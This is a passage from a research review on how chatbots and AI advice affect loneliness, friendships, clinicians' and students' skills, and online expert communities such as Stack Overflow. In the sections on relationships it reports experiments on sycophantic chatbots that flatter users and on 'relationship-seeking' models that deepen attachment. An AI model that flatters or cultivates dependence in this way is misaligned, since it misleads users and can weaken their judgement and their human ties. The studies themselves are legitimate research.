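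The bonus also gave people a reason to hide lapses. As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of those who finished complied for the full fortnight. Dividing the effect by that share, as with the Belarus programme, raises it from 0.10 to only about 0.12 SD.

All the participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who rely on a companion every night, or who feel they can't work without ChatGPT, would probably have refused, so giving up AI could affect them quite differently.

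Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day group were still less lonely than those in the one-day group, and felt more competent and more in control of their lives. They reported using AI less, but usage records shared by about half the participants showed no clear difference. People in the 14-day group may have kept up contacts they had made or revived during the break. Further dropout could also explain the result, since only 442 of the original 625 participants answered this last survey.

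### Giving a chatbot to new users

Most experiments give a chatbot to people who weren't using one for company. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.10 SD.

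After one week and after two, people in the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company than those playing word games. If the chatbot had been satisfying their need for company, this desire should have been weaker. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike also tended to believe that it had improved their relationships, but their scores on the social health scale did not change to match.

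*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run jointly by MIT and OpenAI, that asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. OpenAI's own account, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that 2,539 people joined and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was, and whether they got personal topics, impersonal topics or none. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. But there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

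People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. Usage time wasn't randomly assigned, so this result is no stronger than one from an ordinary survey. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier as a result, and adjusting for her answers from the first day wouldn't account for the breakup.

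Accounts of this trial differ on the effects of voice. The March 2025 paper reports that people who spoke to ChatGPT ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed for the same number of minutes a day. A summary on the MIT Media Lab's website reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The adjustment for minutes may explain the difference. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed for 4.4. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore compares unusually heavy users in the typing group with average users in the voice group, and they may differ in loneliness for reasons unrelated to voice.

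Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with Sam, a bot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than journaling did.

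These students would have lost out by talking to Sam instead of a classmate, but not by talking to Sam instead of writing in a diary. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return when their partner was a person. Li suggests that giving support makes people feel that they matter, and that they never get that chance with a chatbot.

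*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites contrary evidence from De Freitas and colleagues, whose experiments found that companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, apparently because users felt heard. Those experiments were short, and the relief people feel right after a chat may not last. Li's students felt better after talking to Sam but were no less lonely two weeks later. The students also had plenty of potential friends nearby, and the researchers think companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

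A warmer chatbot could plausibly displace more time with other people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effect of warmth on 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to ones that joked, confided in the user and sought a relationship.

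The warmer versions made people more attached. Sadness when the conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and people were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. But warmth made no measurable difference to social health, a score that combines loneliness with connection to family and friends. The estimate was 0.04 SD in favour of the warmer versions (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10), so any harm from warmth over those four weeks must have been tiny. This comparison would not detect a harm that warm and cold models share.

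Attachment to an AI might later displace time with other people. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking.

Only one of these trials compared time with others across randomly assigned chatbots, and it found no displacement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues recruited 1,364 Americans for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). For three weeks, some discussed personal problems with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one.

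Participants in these trials spent little time with the chatbots. Ten minutes of Replika a day for three weeks is 3.5 hours, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about 2.5 hours over the month. Even if every minute came out of time with people (a displacement ratio of 1), they would have lost only five or ten minutes of company a day, which a survey about their social lives would hardly detect.

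### Why starting and stopping give different answers

Researchers can give a chatbot to new users to see what happens in the first few weeks of use, or take it away from settled users to see how much of their earlier life comes back and how quickly. The two effects can differ greatly in size.

Suppose a man spends ten hours a week with friends and then starts using a chatbot. Three weeks later he still sees them for nine and a half hours, because their usual arrangements carry on. After two years he sees them for seven hours, and they have started spending time with other people. He gives up the chatbot for a fortnight and gets back to eight hours. If nothing else changed, the chatbot has reduced his time with friends by three hours a week. A three-week trial that introduced it would have measured a loss of half an hour, and a two-week trial that removed it would have measured a gain of one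 hour. The removal trial misses the other two hours because his friends have become less available. If source weakening is real, deactivation experiments will understate displacement.

Studies that take ChatGPT away can also overstate how much it reduces contact with other people. Someone who has organised her work around ChatGPT and suddenly loses it may have to ask colleagues for help with tasks she once did with a search engine, and so talk to more people than she would have if ChatGPT had never existed.

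New and existing users differed in a similar way during the 2022 formula shortage, when new mothers could turn to breastfeeding more easily than parents who already relied on formula.

The two kinds of trial also study different people. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and most people who are given one don't seem to get hooked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the Replika trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. Li's students were also less likely to keep chatting with Sam than to keep texting their human partners. People who talk to a companion every day for a year are therefore unusual, and a trial that hands out chatbots at random will include few of them. Deactivation experiments can reach such people, but Zhao and colleagues recruited ChatGPT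 users who mostly wanted help with work. A similar trial with long-term users of Replika or Character.AI would come much closer to testing the worry about companions.

### People who already use companions

The studies of long-term companion users are observational, and the people who become users seem to differ greatly from other people to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a sample of student companion users in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of comparable students. In the survey Kirk and colleagues gave before their trial, a third of British adults had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and heavy users of AI in general were 11 times as likely to have done so.

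Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Those who used it mainly for companionship scored about 0.48 SD lower on well-being than other users, a much larger difference than any effect on loneliness or well-being in the trials. Selection probably explains much of this gap, as it does for the gaps between formula-fed and breastfed children. But trials of a few weeks' light use can't rule out harm from years of heavy use.

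Because the survey measured everything at one point in time, it can't show whether companionship lowered well-being or unhappy people sought companionship. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 users who took the first survey, 439 took the second. Most of the others had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who came back had been less intensive users and had lower well-being at the start than those who didn't. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured.

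In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (0.17 SD less for each SD of intensity), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, meaning that chatbots might take up time that would otherwise go to friends. However, they asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they could not measure whether it had fallen. A user whose closest friend moved away that year might chat more, see people less and feel worse, even if the chatbot had not affected her social life.

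Once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use, chatbot use a year earlier did not directly predict later well-being, so the first survey did not help to establish whether use or well-being changed first. Earlier use predicted later well-being only through current use, and all these links were weak. The estimated association between intensive use and well-being through less time with people is about −0.02 SD (−0.17 × 0.14).

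In the first study, more intensive chatbot use overall was associated with higher well-being, but in the follow-up, sustained intensive use was associated with lower well-being. The studies used different statistical models, and an association that changes sign between models is weak evidence of an effect.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) has better information on timing. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times in a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*), so they could check whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness.

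Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. One question gives a noisier measure than a full scale, which is a reason to give the second result more weight. Both results could be true if chatbots make people feel more isolated without changing how many people they can rely on. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

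Knowing which change came first doesn't show that it caused the other. Failing health, for example, might lead someone to start using a chatbot in March and stop seeing friends by June. The Zhao trial offers more convincing evidence about assistants because participants were chosen by lottery to give up AI.

Harm could also depend on how many friends a user has. Sociable people would suffer more if the harm comes from lost company, and isolated people would suffer more if it comes from bad advice. The 2025 survey of Character.AI users measured the size of each person's close network. People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to use the site mainly for companionship, and they confided more in their chatbots. They also tended to have lower well-being, but the researchers found no evidence that using the site for companionship changed that link.

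Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) overstates the study's evidence. The survey shows that people with few friends are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and that companionship users are less happy, but not that companions do more harm to people with few friends. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the effects of an agreeable chatbot did not differ with the strength of people's social networks. So far neither prediction has much support.

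### What happens to friends and partners

Someone can see friends as often as before and still value them less. In Ibrahim and colleagues' first experiment, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want with a personal problem, and they wanted care and reassurance far more from people close to them than from AI. In another experiment, 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and rated its support. An agreeable chatbot got higher ratings than a neutral one for care and reassurance, but not for practical advice.

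The researchers then asked 592 people to discuss a problem with one of these chatbots and to imagine talking it over with a friend, relative or partner. After using the agreeable chatbot, people expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (0.18 SD), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were larger when people imagined talking to a friend or relative than to a romantic partner. People might therefore be more likely to skip these conversations with friends and relatives than with partners.

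In the three-week trial, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The difference is small, and the researchers chose topics on which a chatbot could easily flatter people, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. They also removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so it was less flattering than the assistants most people use. Switching from the agreeable chatbot to an ordinary assistant would probably have a smaller effect.

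Flattering advice might also make people worse at mending a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering AI left people less willing to consider their own role in a conflict. Someone who can't see their own part in a quarrel is less likely to apologise or make the first move, so the friendship may suffer even if the two still meet.

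Ibrahim and colleagues looked for a related effect in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and didn't find it. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were just as able to see the other side. The choice of comparison may matter, because flattery would probably look worse next to an AI that challenges the user than next to a neutral one. Flattery could also change how willing people are to make amends without changing how they assign blame. Neither experiment tracked whether people later made up with anyone.

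When 500 people tried all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. If flattery does weaken friendships, many users will choose a chatbot that weakens theirs.

Interviews suggest that a companion can also raise expectations of other people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes users whose AI partner had set a standard no human partner could meet. Some were more willing to replace friends than romantic partners, and one said they used AI as a substitute when friends let them down. But people in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* were relieved that they could meet their emotional needs without burdening friends or family. A tired friend might be relieved too, though another might feel shut out.

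*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from an online forum about AI companions and found that 1.1% reported replacing a human relationship with an AI one. In 4.1%, the writer had a human partner who knew about the companion, and in 0.7% the writer was keeping it secret. Most posts came from people who were single or didn't mention a partner. These figures can't show how often AI companions damage relationships, because people who post on such a forum are mostly enthusiasts and the posts don't include their partners' accounts.

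None of these researchers surveyed the users' friends or partners. Zhang and colleagues write that family and friends may also lose company and support, but they measured only the users.

The deactivation experiment gives some indirect evidence about whether AI use makes other people less willing to talk to the user. In-person contact rose within two weeks, so those who gave up AI still had friends, relatives or colleagues willing to talk to them. If AI use had badly damaged that willingness, contact would probably have taken longer to recover. But most of these participants had been using ChatGPT for work, and a friend neglected for a year in favour of an AI companion may be much harder to win back.

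## AI advice and the skills of teachers, clinicians and expert communities

AI could weaken friends, clinicians, teachers and online volunteers as advisers, though not in the same way. People may consult them less. The advisers may lose skill, because they get fewer questions or because they rely on AI in their own work. Fewer people may do the work at all. Any of these can happen without the others. A friend may drift away if nobody calls. Clinicians and teachers are paid a salary, and most of them will see as many patients or pupils next year however much people use chatbots. The volunteers who answer strangers' questions online have neither a salary nor a friendship to keep them doing it.

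### Chatbots and visits to the doctor

Some patients already ask a chatbot instead of a doctor. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 25% of American adults have used AI for health information or advice, and that about 14 million have skipped a visit to a provider after doing so. West Health (2026), which ran the survey with Gallup, puts the number of users at over 66 million, so roughly one in five has skipped a visit. But 59% of users did their research before seeing a doctor, which suggests that many use AI to prepare for a visit.

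SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), conducted for the health research organisation KFF, gives higher figures. Of 1,343 adults surveyed in February and March, 29% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health. According to Medical Economics (2026), 42% of those who asked about physical health and 58% of those who asked about mental health did not follow up with a clinician.

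None of these figures is a displacement ratio. A man who stays home after reading that his sore throat will pass might have stayed home anyway. KFF found that 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider, so some of them would not have seen one anyway. Other people go to the doctor because a chatbot tells them that a symptom needs attention. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and 42 never see a clinician. If 15 of the 42 would have seen one had they not asked the chatbot, and 5 of the other 58 went only because of it, the net loss is 10 visits, a displacement ratio of 0.10.

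Researchers faced the same problem when video and phone appointments spread. In 2017 J. Scott Ashwood and colleagues used insurance records, which list the visits patients actually made, to study coughs, sinus infections and similar illnesses in more than 300,000 patients over three years. By comparing people who took up remote appointments with people who didn't, they estimated that 12% of the remote appointments replaced a visit to another provider, a displacement ratio of 0.12, and 88% were extra. Unlike a baby's appetite, demand for care can grow, because people have many minor complaints they would otherwise leave untreated. Chatbots are free and instant, so the extra share may be even higher. But the visits they displace could matter more, because a chatbot, unlike a clinician on a video call, can't send the patient to hospital.

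*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a large experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot by lottery. Those patients received fewer prescriptions, had more tests and adhered less to treatment than patients without access. The physicians' own practices did not seem to change. The researchers attribute the direction of these effects to the caution that developers train into chatbots, and they don't judge whether the patients were better off. A chatbot may therefore reduce a clinician's influence even when the patient still sees the clinician.

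### Endoscopists who worked with AI

None of this shows that clinicians lose skill. The evidence on skill comes from clinicians who use AI themselves, and most of it concerns colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the live video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma.

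*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed AI software at the end of 2021. After installation, colonoscopies were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the software. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before installation and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

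The lottery doesn't help with this comparison, because it began only when the software arrived. Anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. People who had been waiting may have had fewer adenomas than the patients doctors saw first. The researchers tried to adjust for the reason for each examination, but they didn't know it in more than a third of cases.

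With the software on, the same endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, this device raised detection by about 20%, so if their skill and the mix of patients had not changed, they should have found adenomas in about 34% (28.4 × 1.2). The data don't show whether the endoscopists had become worse even with the software on or their patients had fewer adenomas to find.

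Chance may have exaggerated the fall too. About two-thirds of the shortfall in detections came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's initial rate was unusually high, and a group with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next, even if nothing else changes.

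*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory test. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

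| Endoscopists | Detection counted | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (same months as with AI) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI had gone) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI had gone) |

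The experienced Norwegians' odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland the figure was 0.69, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group. But AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' detection in the first place, and people who take little notice of a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it. The inexperienced endoscopists did better with AI and lost most of the gain without it. Their detection rate after AI was removed, 36.3%, was still higher than at the start, but the difference disappears in an analysis that allows for differences between endoscopists. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start carried out 299 of the group's 678 examinations before AI, but only 56 of the 476 after it was removed.

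*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also gives evidence against lasting harm. A single Japanese centre put AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not fall over three years. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling happens while endoscopists alternate between working with and without AI, and fades once the AI is removed.

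### How a clinician differs from a mother's milk supply

A temporary loss would have little in common with a falling milk supply, which happens because the baby takes less milk. In Poland, no patient had stopped consulting a doctor, and the endoscopists still carried out 648 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 before. Slightly less practice for three months is unlikely to have lowered the detection rate of people with decades of experience by a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues propose that reliance on AI left the endoscopists "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which is closer to a loss of willingness than a loss of ability.

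Loss through disuse probably takes much longer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy say they became less sharp at making plans by hand after AI took over much of the work. One physicist reported checking the AI's work but sometimes doubting their own judgement "even when I disagree". Clinicians can therefore lose confidence as well as skill, and one who defers to the AI gives a weaker second opinion even if their knowledge is intact.

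The effects of automation on skill have been studied for longer in pilots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research from 2014 which found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. If clinicians follow the same pattern, they will lose the judgement that patients come to them for before they lose their manual skills.

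*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the decline of a skill that someone used to have, and recommends bringing back the practice that AI displaced. In principle, this is the same remedy as for a low milk supply, which more use often restores. There are no figures on how often more practice restores a clinician's skill.

Losing unaided skill can do harm when the software fails, just as the 2022 formula shortage hit families who could no longer go back to breastfeeding. A doctor also needs independent judgement to notice when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

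The supply of clinicians depends more on training than on patient demand, since hospitals and governments decide how many to train. The danger is that trainees never acquire a skill their teachers had. Each generation of doctors has to learn to read scans, and a trainee who has always had AI mark them may never learn to do it unaided. A study comparing doctors' unaided performance before and after they started using AI would miss this problem, because she has no earlier performance to compare.

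### Pupils, teachers and classmates

The strongest evidence of harm in schools concerns learners. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session a teacher reviewed some mathematics, the students practised, and then they sat a test without help. During practice some classes had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a guarded tutor, and the rest had only their notes and textbooks. The guarded tutor used the same model, but with hints from teachers and instructions to guide students without giving away the answer.

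During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and students with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, the guarded-tutor students did about as well as the books-only students, while the plain-chatbot students scored 17% lower. So the guardrails removed the harm, but the gain in practice didn't carry over to the test.

Adults can also learn less when AI helps them. Scientific American describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, and the others averaged 67%. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check the AI's work.

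*From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays by students at Swiss schools. Of these, 39 linked reliance on AI to thinking less, and eight described AI that made students think harder, such as a tutor that holds back the answer. The essays show what students believe, and measurements of AI's effect on thinking are scarcer. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, but only 21 concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports.

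When AI leaves a student knowing less, it harms the user, which is the argument's third premise. That isn't evidence that teachers have become worse at teaching. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher gave every group the same lesson, and the researchers tested only the students. Harm to students does eventually reach teaching, because some of them become teachers. The formula comparison understates this risk. Girls raised on formula grow up able to make milk, as the American recovery in breastfeeding showed, but a student who never learns algebra can't later teach it.

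Some students seem to ask people fewer questions when they use AI. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. In some classrooms, students took questions to AI instead of classmates, and quiet students asked their teachers even fewer questions than before. Students who worked with AI "peers" reported weaker social cohesion and said the AI handed out answers instead of collaborating. The review lists reported harms but doesn't estimate how common or how large they are. A shy student might also ask a chatbot something she would never have asked aloud, in which case the chatbot hasn't replaced a question to the teacher.

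When pupils take their questions to a chatbot, teachers might teach less well even if their own knowledge stays the same, because they learn what a class has misunderstood partly from what pupils ask. A teacher may then move on to the next topic too early, which would also harm pupils who never use AI. Pupils also learn by explaining problems to their friends, so a pupil whom nobody asks gets less practice. Neither effect is as direct as the effect of feeding on milk supply, because a teacher still has a class to teach every morning.

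Schools hire according to how many pupils they have, so the number of teachers won't fall quickly if pupils ask them fewer questions. Private tutors are at greater risk of losing work, because families pay them by the hour and can stop at any time. In the longer run, a school system might hire fewer teachers if software taught as well as they do. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class.

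### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Online expert communities lack the protection of a paid workforce. On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions in public, and volunteers answer them and vote on the answers. Anyone who later has the same problem can find the exchange with a search engine.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, discuss a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to the comparison sites. It has kept falling since, and by the end of 2025 the site's public data showed fewer than 5,000 new questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its peak in 2014.

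Those totals exaggerate what AI did. Questions had been declining for years before ChatGPT, and programmers had long complained that moderators were quick to close their posts. The comparison with other platforms accounts for this in the first six months, provided the earlier decline would have continued at the same pace. No comparable evidence separates AI's effect from other causes over the following three years. A shrinking forum can also keep shrinking on its own, because fewer questions give volunteers less reason to visit, and slower answers then drive away the remaining askers.

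Chatbots seem to have displaced good questions along with poor ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back on posting by similar amounts. If chatbots had taken only the trivial and repeated questions, the loss might have been harmless, but the average quality of the remaining posts should then have risen.

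Kallel and El Louadi take another explanation more seriously, which is that programmers may now work through the same problems in private chats or on company wikis. In that case they lose no skill, but strangers can no longer benefit from their answers. If an AI company trains on the private chats, some of that knowledge may come back through its products, but a public stock of knowledge will have become a private one.

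In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) mention a similar pattern at Wikipedia, where people read and write less on topics that ChatGPT handles well.

If a mother nurses less, the consequences fall on her and her baby. If a programmer asks a chatbot instead of a forum, she gets her answer, but someone who searches the forum for the same error next year may not find one. Each user contributes so little to the forum that stopping makes no difference to her. The forum may therefore disappear even though all its users would rather keep it, and each user's choice can still be sensible. Chatbots may also get worse if people stop posting, because they learned to program partly from public forums, whereas formula is made from cow's milk and doesn't get worse when mothers stop nursing.

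### The knowledge-collapse model

Acemoglu and colleagues have modelled this kind of loss mathematically. In their model, AI advice can improve every decision for a while and still eventually destroy the community's shared knowledge. The result depends on several assumptions, some better supported than others.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that a community can share, such as how a disease develops or what a bond is, and specific knowledge of a single case, such as one patient's symptoms or one saver's plans. The model treats the two as complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. This is plausible for a saver choosing between portfolios that she has to understand, but less so for a patient who only needs to swallow the right tablet. Kallel and El Louadi count complementarity among the model's more contestable premises.

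The same effort can produce both kinds of knowledge. A doctor who struggles with a diagnosis learns about the patient and also a little about the disease, which colleagues can use. She has no reason to count that benefit to colleagues when she decides how hard to think. Similarly, a programmer who solved her own problem on Stack Overflow left a public answer behind. Much other effort, such as working out a family budget, produces nothing that others can use. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their result still holds when people can direct their effort towards one kind of knowledge, provided they can't separate the two completely.

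In the main version of the model, AI supplies specific advice that replaces some human effort. In practice, AI does not always replace effort. Kallel and El Louadi point to customer-support workers who resolved problems faster with AI. If such workers spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn, AI could add to general knowledge, and the model's central mechanism would fail.

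In the main version of the model, people produce all the shared knowledge, and AI can only collect it and pass it on. This is probably the weakest assumption, since an AI that can write and run code can also discover that a command no longer works and publish the fix. In an extension, AI can generate knowledge too. The main conclusions still hold as long as this is an imperfect replacement for human effort, but the stock of shared knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero.

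Everything then turns on how much less effort people make once they have good advice. Economists call this the *elasticity* of effort, and nobody has measured it for this purpose. Kallel and El Louadi give a simplified version of the model that shows why it matters. With made-up numbers, let

next year's shared knowledge = 0.9 × this year's + 0.1 × average effort

quality of a decision = shared knowledge × specific knowledge

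Before AI, effort is 0.8, which keeps shared knowledge steady at 0.8. People's specific knowledge is 0.5, so the quality of their decisions is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. AI then raises specific knowledge to 0.9.

| Years after AI arrives | Decision quality if effort falls by a quarter | Decision quality if effort falls by half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
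| 20 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Long run | 0.54 | 0.36 |

If effort falls by a quarter, people are permanently better off with AI, but if it falls by half, they are better off for about twenty years and worse off after that. A study five years in would find large gains in both cases, and productivity research would look equally encouraging. The full model predicts a worse outcome because people gain less from learning when there is less shared knowledge to build on, so effort keeps falling. This is the shrinking case of the capacity model used earlier for milk. When AI is accurate enough and effort is elastic enough, the only stable outcome is one with no general knowledge left.

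In the model, people are also all alike and generations don't overlap. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations do overlap and that people differ in what they like doing. Older people can pass on what they know, and she argues that including them would change the paper's central results on stability. Some programmers also answer questions because they enjoy it. A forum that depends mostly on a few such enthusiasts could survive when everyone else turns to AI, but it could fail faster than the model implies if the enthusiasts are the ones who leave.

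Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society may do best with AI advice that is deliberately less accurate than it could be. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a temporary moratorium on such AI while shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. They prefer the paper's other recommendation, better ways to pool what people learn, which always helps in the model. The design of the pooling also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows in a related model that replacing several specialised systems with a single general one makes people worse informed on at least one subject.

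### AI that trains people or frees their time

AI can also strengthen the skills of the people it stands in for. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Average scores afterwards were 38 for those who studied alone, 52 for those who used computer-aided diagnosis and 54 for those taught by an expert, though these figures are rough because each group had only four people. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than the comparison group when they had to stitch without the guidance.

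The Norwegian colonoscopy trainees had no such lasting gain, perhaps because their software pointed out polyps, and finding polyps was the skill they most needed to learn. The surgical trainees still had to make every stitch themselves. Their tool worked rather like a breast pump, which keeps milk flowing when the baby can't nurse. The guarded tutor in Turkey also made students do the work, but they did no better on the test than students with books, so practice with AI isn't always enough.

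AI could also help advisers by saving them time. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard system, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 under the standard system, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse with AI.

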